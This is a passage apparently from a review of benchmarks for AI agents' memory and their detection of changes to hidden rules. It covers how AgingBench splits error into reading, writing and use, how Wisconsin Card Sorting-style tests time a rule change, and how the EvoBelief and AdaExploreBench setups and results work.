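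AgingBench also locates the failure. The experimenters ask the same questions under three conditions: with the agent's normal memory (accuracy A₁), with a perfect search of what the agent stored (A₂), and with the relevant parts of the original conversation supplied directly (A₃). Then

- reading error = A₂ − A₁
- writing error = A₃ − A₂
- use error = 1 − A₃.

If the accuracies are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95, for example, the agent loses 20 percentage points because its search misses facts it stored, 25 because it did not store facts usefully, and 5 because it answers wrongly even when given the evidence. ReScopeBench's measures would show that the notes were incomplete or that the task failed, but not how much each cause contributed to the loss.

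Scores also depend on whether a test asks for a fact directly or requires the agent to use it. When Zhu and colleagues replaced direct questions with tasks that relied on the same facts without stating them, such as drafting an email to "my gym", accuracy fell across the systems they tested. Most of the failed drafts still looked complete. Direct questions therefore tend to overstate how well an agent will act on what it knows.

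### Timing a rule change in games and gridworlds

Several tests from 2026 change a hidden rule and track how the model responds, but they mostly measure recovery rather than detection. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test in which the rule for matching cards changes without warning. It counts a model's guesses from the start of each rule until the model gives five correct answers in a row. A model that finds the new rule on its fourth guess and makes no mistakes after that needs eight guesses. The count includes both the guesses made before the model notices the change and those made while it searches for the new rule. A separate measure, the rate at which a model returns to rules that feedback has already excluded, helps separate the two.

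A model could also learn to predict a rule change by counting its correct answers, before seeing any evidence of the change, because the rule changes as soon as the model has given five correct answers in a row.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also tests an agent in a gridworld where the key that opens a door changes. The agent writes explicit rules about the gridworld, tests them, and withdraws those that fail. The key changes without notice after episode 20 of each 40-episode run. In one version of the room, the agent succeeded in 61.67% of episodes before the change and 95% after it. The first figure includes the early episodes, when the agent was still experimenting, so a performance drop calculated from the two averages would be negative even though the change did not make the task easier.

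The agent's record of its rules could be used to measure detection delay as the number of episodes between the switch and the agent's first loss of trust in the old door rule. Counting until the agent retires the rule would overstate the delay, because retiring a rule takes repeated counterexamples. The main results include success rates but not this delay.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what an agent thinks has changed. Agents choose among four actions in simulated decisions about finance, healthcare and other fields, under a hidden rule that they can investigate with test cases. Partway through, one factor in the rule is replaced by another, and a second factor reverses its effect. The experimenters ask the agents which factors matter, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. They then compare how the answers changed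 with how the rule changed.

The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 63.68% on this comparison. In 36.3% of the eligible episodes, the agents gave identical answers both times. Identical answers do not always mean that an agent noticed nothing, since an agent that had never identified the replaced factor could not report its disappearance. The decision score is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones. For the six models that had clearly learned something, it fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. These models finished between 6.9 and 19.2 points below their earlier level.

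Asking an agent about its beliefs twice per episode can show whether they changed but not when. Wang, Lai and colleagues already remove the questions and answers from what the agent sees afterwards, so that asking does not prompt it to look for a change. They could therefore ask after every batch and record the first batch after which the answer changes.
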